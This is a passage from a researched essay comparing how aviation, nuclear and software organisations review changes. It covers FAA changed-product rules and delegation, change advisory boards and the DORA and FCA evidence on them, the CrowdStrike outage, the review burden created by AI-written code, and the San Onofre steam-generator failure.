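The applicant proposes the classification and the FAA makes the final decision. Regulators and industry disagree about whether a newer rule can itself make a change significant. An international group of aviation authorities argues that it can, because a rule written for a newly understood hazard may show that the original assumptions were wrong. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee, which advises the FAA, disagreed in its *Addendum to Final Report* (2026). It argued that regulators would apply such a test inconsistently, and that one important new rule would make all the other new rules for the affected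 area apply too. Manufacturers might then drop safety improvements to old aircraft because of the cost. The current regulation and guidance don't settle the matter. The regulation requires the FAA to consider revisions to the rules, while the guidance says the importance of a later revision cannot make a change significant.

### Which areas does a change affect?

A change can affect parts that nobody touches. If a manufacturer fits a new wing, the section of fuselage that carries it may look the same but will bear different loads, so the original proof that the section was strong enough no longer applies.

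In July 2026 the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee proposed sorting every part and function into four categories: directly affected, indirectly affected, undetermined and unaffected. The applicant would have to investigate everything in the undetermined category, for example by measuring strain along the fuselage in flight. If the measurements matched those from the old design, the part would count as unaffected. If the applicant did not investigate, or the results were unclear, the part would count as affected.

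Some rules cover more than the parts being changed. Replacing a cockpit display physically changes the display, its bracket and its wiring, but the rule on system safety also requires the engineer to consider what pilots would do if the display misled them, and which other systems depend on the same information.

The committee had earlier wanted to consider cost when drawing these boundaries, but it accepted the foreign regulators' objection to this. Under its revised proposal, applicants would first identify everything the change affects and only then ask for an exception on grounds of cost. Otherwise, an applicant could leave an expensive part out of the affected area and never have to argue that meeting the newer rule would be impractical, so reviewers would have no request to refuse.

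### A longer fuselage

In one example from the FAA's guidance, a manufacturer wants to lengthen a large aircraft by 20 feet to carry more passengers. The heavier aircraft needs landing gear with four wheels instead of two. The longer cabin makes the change significant, so the current rules apply by default.

The manufacturer wants to keep the fuel tank access covers unchanged. Mechanics remove these wing panels to get into the tanks. The covers are in an affected area because the new wheels will throw runway debris at the wing in a different pattern. A rule adopted after the original certification requires covers to resist fire and likely impacts, but the manufacturer argues that redesigning them would be impractical.

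The next step is to look at the accident record. In 200 million departures of large jets, there had been one accident of this kind in which more than a tenth of the passengers died, and one with injuries. The manufacturer expects to build more than 2,000 of the aircraft, each flying five times a day, or about 3.65 million departures a year in total. At the historical rate, the fleet would have an accident of either severity roughly every 27 years. According to the guidance, stronger covers on a newly developed aircraft would take a little extra labour. The FAA therefore finds that the latest rule is practical and applies it. It would probably have reached the same result without this analysis, because it regards weak covers where debris is likely to hit them as an unsafe feature in any design.

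In a second example from the same guidance, by contrast, the FAA accepts the older rule for a company converting a passenger aircraft to carry freight. If a hole opens in the fuselage at altitude, air rushes out and can collapse the floor. The original aircraft could survive a hole of 1.1 square feet, and the newer rule would require it to survive one of 5.74 square feet. With the company's proposed reinforcements, the converted aircraft could survive a hole of 3.65 square feet at the front and 2.65 at the back. Making it survive larger holes would require major work on the floor beams.

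Cost and partial compliance explain the difference, not the accident figures. There had been four accidents of this second kind in 200 million departures, and the company expected 2,000 aircraft to fly twice a day, which works out at about one accident every 34 years. The guidance describes the freighter as "nearly in full compliance" with the newer rule. This is generous, because the largest hole the aircraft could survive at the back was less than half the required size. That is still 2.4 times better than the original design, but an applicant can make the same floor look good or bad by choosing which rule to compare it with.

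Under the guidance, an applicant cannot justify an exception by arguing that it is a small company or that redrawing the plans would be expensive. If the FAA grants an exception because of a particular design feature, it records the feature in the type certificate's data sheet so that later changes must preserve it. In 2024, Congress directed the FAA to propose a rule requiring public comment before the agency grants an exception for impracticality. The committee has suggested posting the proposed exceptions on the website where the FAA already publishes draft guidance.

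### How bad, and how often?

Once the applicant knows which rules apply, it has to show that the changed aircraft meets them. For systems such as flight controls and displays, the central document is the safety assessment. Engineers list each system's functions and work out what would happen if each function stopped working or worked incorrectly. They assign each effect a severity class, and FAA guidance limits how probable failures in each class may be. The last column of the table shows what these limits would mean for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

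| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour | In the example fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 times a year |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 30 times a year |
| Hazardous | Crew may be unable to cope, a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | Once in 3 years |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | Once in 330 years |

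The one-in-a-billion figure came from a rough calculation. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these accidents, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that a large aircraft might have about 100 possible catastrophic failures. Keeping the total at one per 10 million hours meant that each failure could happen at most once per billion hours.

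Nobody can test for this directly, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of components. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that two independent sensors both fail in a given hour is one in 10 billion. This calculation assumes the sensors fail independently, but a leak, a fire or a shared software fault could disable both at once. The rules therefore also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophic effect.

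The severity class determines most of the work that follows. In the sensor example, a single sensor would just meet the limit for a major effect. If engineers reclassified the effect as hazardous, the same sensor would fail 100 times more often than allowed, and the aircraft would need a second one or some other protection. Higher classes also require more detailed failure analysis and more rigorous software development, while a minor effect may need only a short written justification.

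Classification often depends on how engineers expect pilots to respond. A fault may be minor if the pilots notice it and respond correctly within a few seconds, and catastrophic if they don't. Engineers who are too optimistic about the pilots will choose too low a class, and every later calculation can then be correct but use too weak a safety standard. Classification is therefore the step where an advocate of the change has the most to gain and an honest mistake can most easily do harm.

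Federal law now generally bars the FAA from delegating findings about a feature whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic until the agency has reviewed and validated the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. The FAA also quotes a legal definition of safety-critical information that includes the safety assessment of any system whose failure could have hazardous or catastrophic effects.

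### Employees who approve on the FAA's behalf

Under delegation, a regulator lets a company's own employees grant approvals on the regulator's behalf. The FAA has delegated approvals for decades because it has too few engineers to check every drawing and attend every test. The main form of delegation today is the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). A company with an ODA sets up an internal unit whose members act for the FAA, although the company pays their salaries. Unit members can find that a part complies with the rules, and some units may issue supplemental type certificates.

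The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that people acting for the FAA performed more than 90 percent of its certification activities. Those activities range from testing pilots to approving aircraft designs, and the figure counts a routine inspection the same as a judgement about flight controls. It shows that the FAA relies heavily on delegation, but not how many of the difficult decisions it delegates.

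The FAA itself issues type certificates and decides whether a change is significant, which rules apply and whether to write special conditions for a novel feature. It can keep other work instead of delegating it, and it can reverse a delegate's decision at any time. When it approved a new Boeing model in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had done or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts.

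Supporters of delegation point out that the engineers who know a design best usually work for the company that made it. A regulator that did everything itself would be slow, and its staff would spend much of their time on routine checks. The FAA also thinks it can supervise organisations more efficiently than large numbers of individual delegates, according to a passage from its current procedures quoted in *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025) by NATA, a trade group.

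Some direct evidence on quality comes from a test that began in September 2025, in which Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for some new aircraft in alternate weeks. Over eight months the FAA (2026) saw comparable production quality findings in Boeing's weeks and its own, and in July 2026 it let Boeing resume issuing all the certificates for two of its aircraft families. The test was sensible, and regulators could copy it elsewhere, but its results may not apply to design approval. These certificates confirm that an aircraft is fit to leave the factory, and checking an aircraft against an approved design is easier to standardise than judging whether a new design is safe. Boeing also knew that the FAA was comparing the two sets of weeks.

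The main objection to delegation is that a unit member who delays an approval costs his employer money, and his employer controls his career. The FAA may also lose the expertise it needs to supervise him if its own engineers stop doing the work. In 2017, unions representing FAA staff, which had jobs to protect, objected to plans to delegate more. According to *Aircraft Certification “Transformation”* (2019), they asked managers why the agency wanted to change a system that had produced the safest period in aviation history. By the unions' account, the managers cited pressure from Congress, industry complaints that FAA involvement held up projects, and a lack of resources, but not any expected improvement in safety.

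According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, Congress tightened the rules after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes raised concerns about delegation and changes to existing designs. The current procedures are in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2025), issued that October. The FAA's 2024 draft of these procedures covered company interference with unit members and the members' freedom to talk to the FAA. For companies that hold type certificates, it also covered FAA approval of the people chosen for the unit and the assignment of FAA advisors to them. Since March 2026, the FAA has also required annual ethics training, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Rolls Out Mandatory Ethics Training for Aviation Teams* (2026).

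These rules protect a unit member who has doubts and wants to raise them, but they are less useful when the member shares his colleagues' training and sincerely agrees with them. An FAA advisor from outside the company might help in that case, if the advisor has the time and knowledge to disagree.

### Compared with nuclear practice

A nuclear plant approves most changes on its own authority, while any major change to an aircraft needs the FAA's approval, even if it clearly improves safety. When an FAA delegate gives that approval, one employee may propose the change and another employee of the same company may review it, as at a nuclear plant. But the aviation reviewer is legally using the FAA's authority, and the FAA decides how much of it to delegate.

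A significant change to an aircraft can force the manufacturer to meet rules that did not exist when the FAA first approved the design, whereas the nuclear change rule does not require a plant to adopt newer standards when it makes a change. The aviation requirement gradually brings old designs up to date, but it also gives the manufacturer a reason to limit a change so that it doesn't count as significant, or to put off an improvement that would.

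## How software changes are reviewed, and whether review boards help

Software changes much more often than reactors or aircraft do. In a sample of British financial firms, the average firm made 35,000 technology changes in 2019, almost 100 a day, according to The Full FX's *FCA Highlights Risks of Technological Change*. No committee could review each of these as closely as the FAA reviews a new wing, so many organisations sort changes by risk and send the riskier ones to a change advisory board. Others rely on review by colleagues, automated tests and gradual release. Surveys have found that boards slow delivery, and have found no sign that they reduce failures. But this evidence comes from ordinary software and is a much weaker guide to rare and severe failures.

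### Standard, normal and emergency changes

The review board model draws heavily on ITIL, widely used guidance on running IT services. AWS's *Change enablement in ITIL®4* quotes ITIL's definition of a change, which includes adding, modifying or removing anything that could directly or indirectly affect a service. A new setting can therefore count as a change, as new code does.

ITIL has three types of change. A standard change is routine and low-risk, and follows a documented procedure. The organisation assesses and approves that procedure once, in advance, so staff can repeat it without asking again. Atlassian, which sells change-management software, gives adding storage and replacing a failing router with an identical one as examples.

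A normal change has no approved procedure, so somebody must assess, schedule and authorise it. Under Metro State University's procedure, *Change Enablement*, the depth of the assessment depends on the risk. A high-risk change, such as a switch to another data centre, may go to the change advisory board. Luxoft's *What is a change advisory board (CAB)* describes the board's job as evaluating impact, feasibility and risk. An emergency change cannot wait for the next meeting, perhaps because a service is down, so a few board members meet to consider it.

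The Government of British Columbia's *Change Management* calls for a board to approve standard changes as well as normal ones. But the current edition of ITIL replaced the board with a "change authority", a role that organisations can delegate, according to MKC Training's *ITIL 4’s Move from Change Management to Change Enablement*. Metro State notes that peer review or automated testing can fill this role, so a company can now follow ITIL without a board.

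Sorting changes into types is a form of screening, and the standard category has the same weakness as screening at a nuclear plant. Once an organisation lists a kind of change as standard, nobody has to justify the next change of that kind. This works well for identical routers, and less well for changes that look alike but contain different things.

### Peer review, tests and staged release

In the main alternative, a developer submits a small change to the team's shared code, and a colleague must read and approve it before it goes in. Automated tests run on every submission. The team then releases the new version to a small share of users or machines, watches for problems, and either widens the release or reverses it.

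DORA, a research group at Google Cloud, recommends peer review and automated testing over approval by outsiders. Many regulations require someone other than the author to approve a change, so that no individual controls the whole process. A colleague's approval can meet that requirement, and the system that stores the code can record who wrote and who approved each change. Teams can also add automatic limits. In one example from DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, the system blocks any change that would raise computing costs above a set amount, even if a colleague has approved it.

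DORA objects to review boards because people far removed from a change may not understand its implications, which is often true. But a colleague who understands the change well probably shares the author's training, deadline and assumptions, as the managers at Flixborough shared each other's. Organisations therefore tend to face a trade-off between reviewers' knowledge of the system and their independence.

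Staged release avoids part of this problem because it can reveal faults that nobody foresaw, such as a new version crashing the first thousand machines that receive it. Nuclear engineers can't do the same with a new pump, because they can't fit it to just a small fraction of a reactor. However, a staged release only catches faults that appear quickly and affect something the team is measuring. A change that lets more dangerous requests past a misuse filter might cause no visible problem at any stage.

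### What the surveys found

DORA's researchers have asked about approvals since 2014, when Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014) analysed more than 9,200 survey responses from technical professionals. In that survey, external approval was associated with much slower delivery and did "almost nothing to improve stability", according to Continuous Delivery's *The 2014 State of DevOps Report is here* (2014). Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim reached a similar conclusion in their 2018 book *Accelerate*, using surveys from 2014 to 2017. In a passage reproduced in Johnston's *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes* (2021), they found no correlation between external approval and the share of changes that failed, and judged external approval worse than having no approval process.

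The 2019 survey, with almost 1,000 respondents, looked at approvals more closely. It asked people about the main application they worked on:

- how often their organisation released changes to it
- how long a finished change took to reach users
- how long it took to restore service after a failure
- what percentage of changes degraded the service and needed a fix

The researchers used the answers to sort respondents into four groups, from elite to low performers. Low performers typically released between once a month and once every six months, and 46 to 60 percent of their changes failed. In each of the other three groups, the typical failure rate was 0 to 15 percent.

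In DORA's survey, respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if significant changes needed approval from an outside body, such as a board, or from a senior manager. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower failure rate. In its summary, it made the stronger claim that boards harm stability as well as speed. Respondents who clearly understood their organisation's approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers, so confusing procedures may be part of the problem.

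The researchers' explanation is that when approval takes weeks, finished changes pile up and go out together, and a large release is more likely to fail. Their data supported this. To see how strong the effect can be, suppose a team finishes five changes each working day, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of containing a serious fault.

| Release schedule | Changes per release | Chance that a release contains a fault | Expected faults per month |
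|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 5 | 5% | 1 |
| Every five working days | 25 | 22% | 1 |
| Every 20 working days | 100 | 63% | 1 |

The monthly release is about 13 times more likely to contain a fault than a daily one, but the team produces the same number of faults either way. Failures per release therefore rise partly because each release contains more changes. Larger batches also make faults harder to trace, because the team has to consider 100 changes instead of five. Reversing the release removes 99 changes that may have been fine, and changes that work separately can interfere with each other when released together.

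A board could still make monthly releases as safe as unreviewed daily ones, but in this example it would have to catch about 95 percent of the faults. If the team cared only about the total number of faults, any board that caught some of them would be an improvement, apart from the drawbacks of the delay.

### Objections to the surveys

Two of the four measures are about speed, which makes the figure of 2.6 less striking. Waiting for a board delays changes, so organisations with boards will tend to score worse even if their software is equally reliable.

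The failure measure is also coarse. Respondents chose from ranges, the lowest of which was 0 to 15 percent. An organisation whose board had cut failures from 8 percent of changes to 2 percent would have given the same answer before and after. The survey could have detected a board that greatly reduced failures at a very unreliable organisation, but not one that improved an organisation already in the lowest range.

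Some organisations may also have review boards because they were already performing badly. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* argues against boards but acknowledges that companies sometimes set them up after a series of failed releases. DORA likewise observes that organisations often respond to release problems by adding approvals. Size could matter too, since respondents at organisations with more than 5,000 employees tended to be lower performers. DORA blames this partly on heavy processes and partly on software whose parts depend too closely on one another. A survey taken at one moment can't fully separate these explanations. A larger sample wouldn't fix this because, as Third Bit's *Observational Studies and Natural Experiments* points out, it makes an estimate more precise without making it causal.

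The researchers recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth, and they acknowledge that the sample is probably limited to people familiar with the methods under study. DZone's *More Harm Than Good* objects that people who think well of themselves tend to answer several questions favourably, which makes the answers correlate. Someone fed up with an employer might also describe both its approvals and its software as bad. HackerNoon's *Bye Bye DORA* adds that DORA does not publish its raw data, so outsiders can't check for such effects.

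Still, the researchers did not find the expected benefit in several surveys over five years, and a large benefit should have shown up in at least one of them. Puppet's *2020 State of DevOps Report*, a separate survey, found that firms that involved employees heavily in change management were more than five times as likely to do it very effectively. The firms with the heaviest manual processes involved their employees least. The evidence suggests that boards are slow and don't prevent many everyday failures.

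A survey of this kind could miss a board's effect on rare disasters. Suppose that one software change in 100,000 would cause a disaster, and that a board would stop half of those. A firm making 35,000 changes a year would expect a disaster about every three years without the board and every six years with it. The firm might gladly accept some delay for that. But the board would lower the overall failure rate by only 0.0005 percentage points, which no survey of this kind could detect. For the same reason, a board could not easily prove that it is worth having. DORA's measures also count a broken button and a destroyed database as one failure each, and firms score better on them by recovering quickly, which helps little when the harm is permanent.

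### A million changes at British financial firms

Records of actual changes measure failure more finely than survey answers do. In February 2021, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a review of how financial firms change their technology. It found that failed changes caused a quarter of the high-severity incidents that harmed consumers and markets. The FCA analysed more than a million changes that firms made in 2019 and supplemented this analysis with questionnaires and workshops.

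Only 1.6 percent of changes led to an incident. Among changes that firms classed as major, 3.8 percent did, causing 2,600 incidents, according to Out-Law's *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers*. HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that participants in the regulator's workshops attributed the difference to the complexity of major changes and the difficulty of breaking them into smaller pieces. Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had higher success rates, which is consistent with DORA's account of large batches.

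Boards approved more than 90 percent of the major changes they reviewed, and some firms' boards rejected no changes all year. The regulator said this "raises questions" about boards as a way of assuring safety. Osborne Clarke's *FCA publishes analysis of risks and impact of new technology* (2021) describes a tendency towards "rubber-stamping", and Johnston, whose company sells automated change controls, calls boards risk theatre.

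The approval rate alone cannot support that conclusion. If 3.8 percent of major changes are going to cause an incident, a board with perfect foresight would approve the other 96.2 percent. The rate could also be high because teams, fearing rejection, test more carefully, drop their weakest proposals or fix problems informally before the meeting. US nuclear plants similarly withdrew changes that would have needed a license amendment.

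Out-Law's summary of the review gives about 80 customer-facing incidents per firm, which implies a sample of roughly two dozen firms. On average, each would then have made about 2,900 major changes in the year, or 55 a week, and about 110 of those would have caused incidents. A board that saw every change and refused none would have approved all 110, and would have had only a few minutes for each proposal. The regulator suggested that boards may work more like "flight control" than assurance, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021). In that role, a board would mainly stop two teams from altering connected systems on the same night. This is useful, and DORA also sees a continuing role for boards in coordination, but a board's approval does not necessarily mean that a change has passed a safety review.

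Emergency changes, which often skip the usual scrutiny, caused incidents 1.5 percent of the time, slightly less than changes overall. The regulator's explanations for the lower rate included greater awareness of risk, so the rate may not be further evidence against review. An incident is also often already open when staff make an emergency change, so a further failure might not count as a new incident.

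The review also contains evidence in favour of governance, since firms whose arrangements had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents than firms with newer ones. This is only suggestive because there were so few firms, and governance arrangements include much more than boards. Judging the boards themselves would require knowing how many proposals teams withdrew or altered because of them, and whether changes just risky enough to need a board failed less often than changes just below that level.

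### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. The company had a careful release process for its code, but the faulty update did not go through it because the company did not classify the update as code.

CrowdStrike's customers install a program called a sensor, which watches their computers for signs of attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating it. New versions of the sensor went through automated and manual tests, then to CrowdStrike's own computers, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The other kind of update, Rapid Response Content, consisted of data files that gave the sensor new patterns of behaviour to look for. An automated checker examined each file, but CrowdStrike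 did not release the files in stages.

In March 2024 CrowdStrike stress-tested a new template for these files and released the first file based on it. Three more followed in April, and all four worked. On 19 July the company released another two. One contained bad data, but a bug in the checker let it through. When sensors loaded the file, they tried to read beyond their available memory, and Windows crashed.

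CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. That was fast by ordinary standards, but withdrawing the file could not fix computers that had already crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), about 99 percent of Windows sensors were not back online until 29 July.

CrowdStrike said it had trusted the update because of the stress test in March, the automated checker and the success of the earlier files. These were reasons to trust this kind of update in general, but none was a test of the new file on a real computer. In ITIL's terms, the company was treating the files much like standard changes, although each one contained new data that could affect every sensor that loaded it.

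A faster route was reasonable because attackers change their methods quickly and customers are exposed while they wait for an update. But even an hour's trial on a small group of computers would probably have revealed a fault that crashed computers when the update loaded. CrowdStrike promised to release future content in stages, starting with a small group, and to give customers more control over when they received it. By August it had added deployment stages and acceptance checks, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024).

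A change advisory board might well have approved the file. Its members would have seen a routine update of a type that had already succeeded four times, and they would have been unlikely to find a memory error by discussing it. So the outage is better evidence for staged release than for boards. It also shows the danger of screening changes by their form. Under the nuclear rule, screening depends on whether any kind of change could adversely affect a design function, while CrowdStrike's process depended on whether an update was code or data. Many AI safeguards would count as data under that distinction, because a filter's threshold is a number and a system prompt is text.

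### AI-written code and the reviewers' workload

Peer review depends on colleagues having time to read each other's work, and AI has made code much quicker to write. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025, 90 percent of whom used AI at work. People who relied more on AI reported that their teams delivered more changes but also had more instability, meaning more releases that needed immediate repair or unplanned follow-up work.

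A year earlier, DORA had estimated that each 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5 percent less throughput and 7.2 percent more instability. By 2025, adoption was associated with higher throughput, but still with more instability. Google Cloud (2025) attributes the instability to a larger volume of changes reaching organisations that lack strong automated tests and fast feedback. DORA also found no evidence that teams that used AI heavily suffered less from instability, as they might if they could repair faults faster.

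These surveys have the same weaknesses as the earlier ones, and people seem to be poor judges of how AI affects their own work. DORA cites an experiment by METR, a research organisation, in which AI tools slowed developers by 19 percent, though they believed they had become 20 percent more efficient. The results also reflect an earlier way of working, since in mid-2025, 61 percent of respondents never used AI as an agent that makes changes largely unsupervised.

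More recent figures come mainly from companies that sell tools for measuring software teams. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) describes AI writing code at scale while engineers increasingly review it. Faros found more volume and lower quality at every later stage, from review to live use, and the gap widened as adoption increased. Faros says this challenges DORA's view that good engineering practices offer protection. LinearB's *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code* reports that teams accept AI-assisted changes less than half as often as changes people write alone.

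That low acceptance rate is as hard to interpret as the boards' high approval rate. Reviewers may be catching bad code, or they may be too busy to get to it. Some evidence on workload points the other way. Velosa's *Acceleration Whiplash* cites a year-long study of 300 engineers at one company in which reviews took 31.8 percent less time once the company had integrated AI properly. Faster reviews could reflect clearer code and better tools, or less careful reading. In *Balancing AI tensions*, Baolin and Harvey concluded from a qualitative analysis that engineers often spend the time they save writing code on checking it.

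An engineer with ten hours a week for review can spend half an hour on each of 20 changes. If AI doubles the number of changes to 40, she must either halve the time she spends on each or let 20 more pile up every week. With a backlog, peer review starts to cause the same delays and large batches that DORA criticised review boards for. Automated tests can check some of the extra changes, but only for faults that somebody has thought to test for. Staged release also gets harder, because a team trialling dozens of changes at once may see that something has gone wrong but not know which change caused it.

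## How a change is kept out of full review: San Onofre and the 737 MAX

Engineers usually know where an approval threshold lies before they design a change. Staying below it can spare a nuclear plant months or years of regulatory review, or spare an aircraft manufacturer's customers the expense of retraining pilots. So the threshold influences which designs engineers propose and how they describe them. Southern California Edison planned new steam generators for its San Onofre plant on the assumption that they would not need a license amendment, and one of them leaked within a year of entering service. Boeing presented a new flight-control function on the 737 MAX as an extension of an old one, and 346 people died in two crashes.

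### Replacement steam generators at San Onofre

Each of San Onofre's two working reactors had two steam generators, about 65 feet tall. Hot radioactive water from the reactor flowed through thousands of thin U-shaped tubes and boiled clean water outside them, and the steam drove a turbine. The tube walls kept the radioactive water in. By the early 2000s the tubes were wearing out, and in 2004 Edison hired Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to make four replacements. The overhaul cost $670 million, according to KPBS's *Inspector Faults Regulator On San Onofre Nuclear Plant Review*.

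The replacements could not be exact copies because the old tube alloy cracked and corroded, and the better alloy conducted about 10 percent less heat. To produce the same power from the same space, Mitsubishi increased the heating surface by 11 percent, partly by raising the number of tubes in each generator from 9,350 to 9,727.

Edison chose its approval route before Mitsubishi had finished the design. Edison wrote in its specification that it intended to justify the generators under 50.59, the rule for changes that a plant approves itself. In its analysis of the failure, released with NRC's *Mitsubishi Heavy Industries* (2013), Mitsubishi acknowledges that this plan imposed "physical and other constraints" on the design. Edison told the NRC of the plan in June 2006, more than three years before it began installing the first pair of generators.

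This was normal in the industry. Of the 65 US plants with steam generators, 53 had replaced them under 50.59 since 1989, and only six replacements had followed a license amendment, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014). A company spending hundreds of millions of dollars also has to assume something about approval. But once that assumption is in the specification, a designer who finds a safer option that needs an amendment has a reason to reject it.

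Mitsubishi's designers met this problem when they considered the void fraction, the share of the steam and water mixture that is steam. A high void fraction leaves less water around the tubes to damp their vibration. A joint Edison and Mitsubishi team recognised that the new design had a higher void fraction than Mitsubishi's earlier ones. The team considered widening the channel that returns water to the bottom of the generator, enlarging the openings in the plates that support the tubes, and removing one of the plates, but rejected each change because it had unacceptable consequences. According to Mitsubishi's analysis, one difficulty was that the changes might make the design harder to justify under 50.59.

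Edison had recognized the danger of tube wear. *SONGS Shutdown not due to ASLB and Public hearings* (Hawkins, 2013), an email to the NRC from a critic of the company, quotes a 2004 letter to Mitsubishi from Dwight Nunn, an Edison vice president. Nunn wrote that the old and new generators "aren't like-for-like replacements" and feared that the designers might inadvertently introduce flaws that led to tube wear. In 2005 he asked Mitsubishi to tackle the high void fraction. The letters show that Edison took the problem seriously, which counts against the idea that it knowingly bought bad equipment. They also show that a senior manager considered the generators a new and difficult design.

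### The leak and the closure

On 31 January 2012 operators shut down Unit 3 because one of its steam generators was leaking. The leak reached about 82 gallons a day, below the license limit of 150. Edison estimated that a member of the public would have received at most 0.00005 millirem, one two-millionth of the annual limit. But inspectors found that tubes had been rubbing against each other. Eight tubes failed pressure tests, so they might also have failed in some accidents.

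Fast-moving steam and water can make a tube vibrate, and above a critical speed the vibration grows sharply. Mitsubishi had fitted bars between the tubes, with unusually small gaps, and these stopped the tubes from swaying sideways. But the bars did not press on the tubes hard enough to stop them from moving along the plane of their own curve. Mitsubishi had improved its manufacturing for Unit 3, and the more uniform parts roughly halved the force between the bars and the tubes. About 160 tubes in each Unit 3 generator rubbed against their neighbours, compared with two tubes in the whole of Unit 2, which had run for longer.

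Mitsubishi's computer model had also underestimated both the void fraction and the flow speed. It underestimated the speed partly because Mitsubishi's engineers had used the wrong definition of the gap between tubes. The NRC later cited Edison for failing to verify this part of the design.

Edison proposed to restart Unit 2 at 70 percent power for up to 150 days. In May 2013 a panel of NRC judges ruled that the process for approving the restart amounted to a license amendment, which would have let opponents demand a hearing. Edison announced on 7 June that it would close both reactors for good, and the commission later vacated the ruling as moot.

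### What Edison's evaluation left out

Edison decided during screening that only three changes needed a full evaluation, all of them to calculation methods. In the evaluation, it wrote "N/A" for the seven criteria that apply to physical changes. It answered no to the eighth criterion, which covers methods, and concluded that it could install the generators without an amendment.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General compared the screening with San Onofre's safety analysis report and found at least 14 changed methods that the screening did not mention. An experienced NRC inspector who made a similar check thought Edison should have screened and evaluated at least 15 of the 41 computer codes listed in one section. These omissions do not prove that Edison needed an amendment, because some of the changes might have passed screening. In 2014, NRC staff said they lacked the information to tell.

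Two NRC managers who reviewed the package for the inspector general also objected to how Edison had treated the equipment itself. Under the industry guidance, if a plant must redo an analysis to show that new equipment still meets its requirements, the change counts as adverse and needs a full evaluation. Edison had redone such analyses but screened the changes out of full evaluation. The managers also found unsupported claims, such as a statement that the new materials were a "vast improvement".

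In one dispute, the test a change had to meet depended on how it was classified. Edison had replaced one stress-analysis program, ANSYS, with another, ABAQUS, and reported that their results agreed to within 1 percent. It classified this as a change to one element of its existing method, for which matching results are enough. NRC inspectors classified it as a new method, which is allowed only if the NRC has already approved it for the intended application. They cited Edison for a minor violation because its evaluation had not addressed earlier approval, but decided that no amendment was necessary because the NRC had accepted ABAQUS in "similar" applications elsewhere. The inspector general objected that the rule requires approval for the "intended" application, not a "similar" one. The acting head of the NRC's reactor office was inclined to agree with Edison's original classification.

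The baseline had a more serious gap. San Onofre's safety analysis report did not describe how the designers of the original generators had modelled the flow of steam and water, so an NRC inspector concluded that the report contained no method for Edison to depart from. The eighth criterion therefore did not cover the flow calculation, which was wrong, though it did cover the stress calculations, on which the two programs agreed.

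In 2009, a team of three NRC inspectors examined the package as one of 35 items over about two weeks. The lead inspector for the package had come to the job straight from college, and this was roughly his second inspection of the kind. He spent two or three days on it and found no problem. When the inspector general later showed him some of the methods missing from the screening, he said he would have expected to see them there. One of the managers who reviewed the package thought the standard inspection did not allow enough hours to examine it properly.

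The inspector general concluded that there was "no assurance" that the 2009 team had been right to accept Edison's decision. A typical US reactor had about 475 screenings and only five full evaluations a year, so inspectors could look at just a small sample, which helps explain why the team missed the problem.

### The companies' defence and the NRC's

In February 2013, Senator Barbara Boxer and Representative Edward Markey accused Southern California Edison and Mitsubishi of knowing about serious design problems before installation. They said the companies had rejected safety modifications and avoided a more rigorous review (Los Angeles Times, *Edison ignored safety risks at San Onofre, Sen. Boxer says*, 2013). Edison denied this, and on 8 March it cited a passage in which Mitsubishi said the vibration calculations had found the flow conditions acceptable (Southern California Edison, 2013).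 Five days later, Edison said a letter from Mitsubishi to the NRC proved the allegations false and confirmed that nobody had sacrificed safety measures for licensing reasons.

Mitsubishi said in its defence that nobody in the industry had seen this type of vibration in this kind of steam generator. Under a Japanese engineering guideline, designers who had controlled sideways vibration did not need to consider this type. Mitsubishi also argued that the rejected changes were never aimed at the vibration that caused the leak, and that a more accurate flow model would still have shown an adequate margin against the vibration that designers then worried about. This is a fair answer to the charge that the companies knew the generators would fail, but it does not address the narrower criticism that the approval route influenced which options they kept.

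Edison's chief executive defended the 50.59 route at a 2013 news conference, in remarks that Hawkins reproduces. He said, correctly, that the phrase "like for like" does not appear in the rule. He described the rule as a test of whether new equipment has essentially the same "form, fit and function" as the old, but that is not one of its eight criteria. A generator can fit the same space and do the same job yet be more likely to malfunction, which the second criterion covers. He also pointed out that Edison had obtained amendments for the parts of the project that changed the plant's technical specifications.

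NRC staff defended the 50.59 rule in *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015). They attributed the failure to a design error that nobody had recognised and that Edison therefore could not have considered in its evaluation. They said a plant must verify its design before it applies the rule, which only determines who approves the change. They left the rule unchanged but planned more training for inspectors and a correction to a misleading sentence in the industry guidance.

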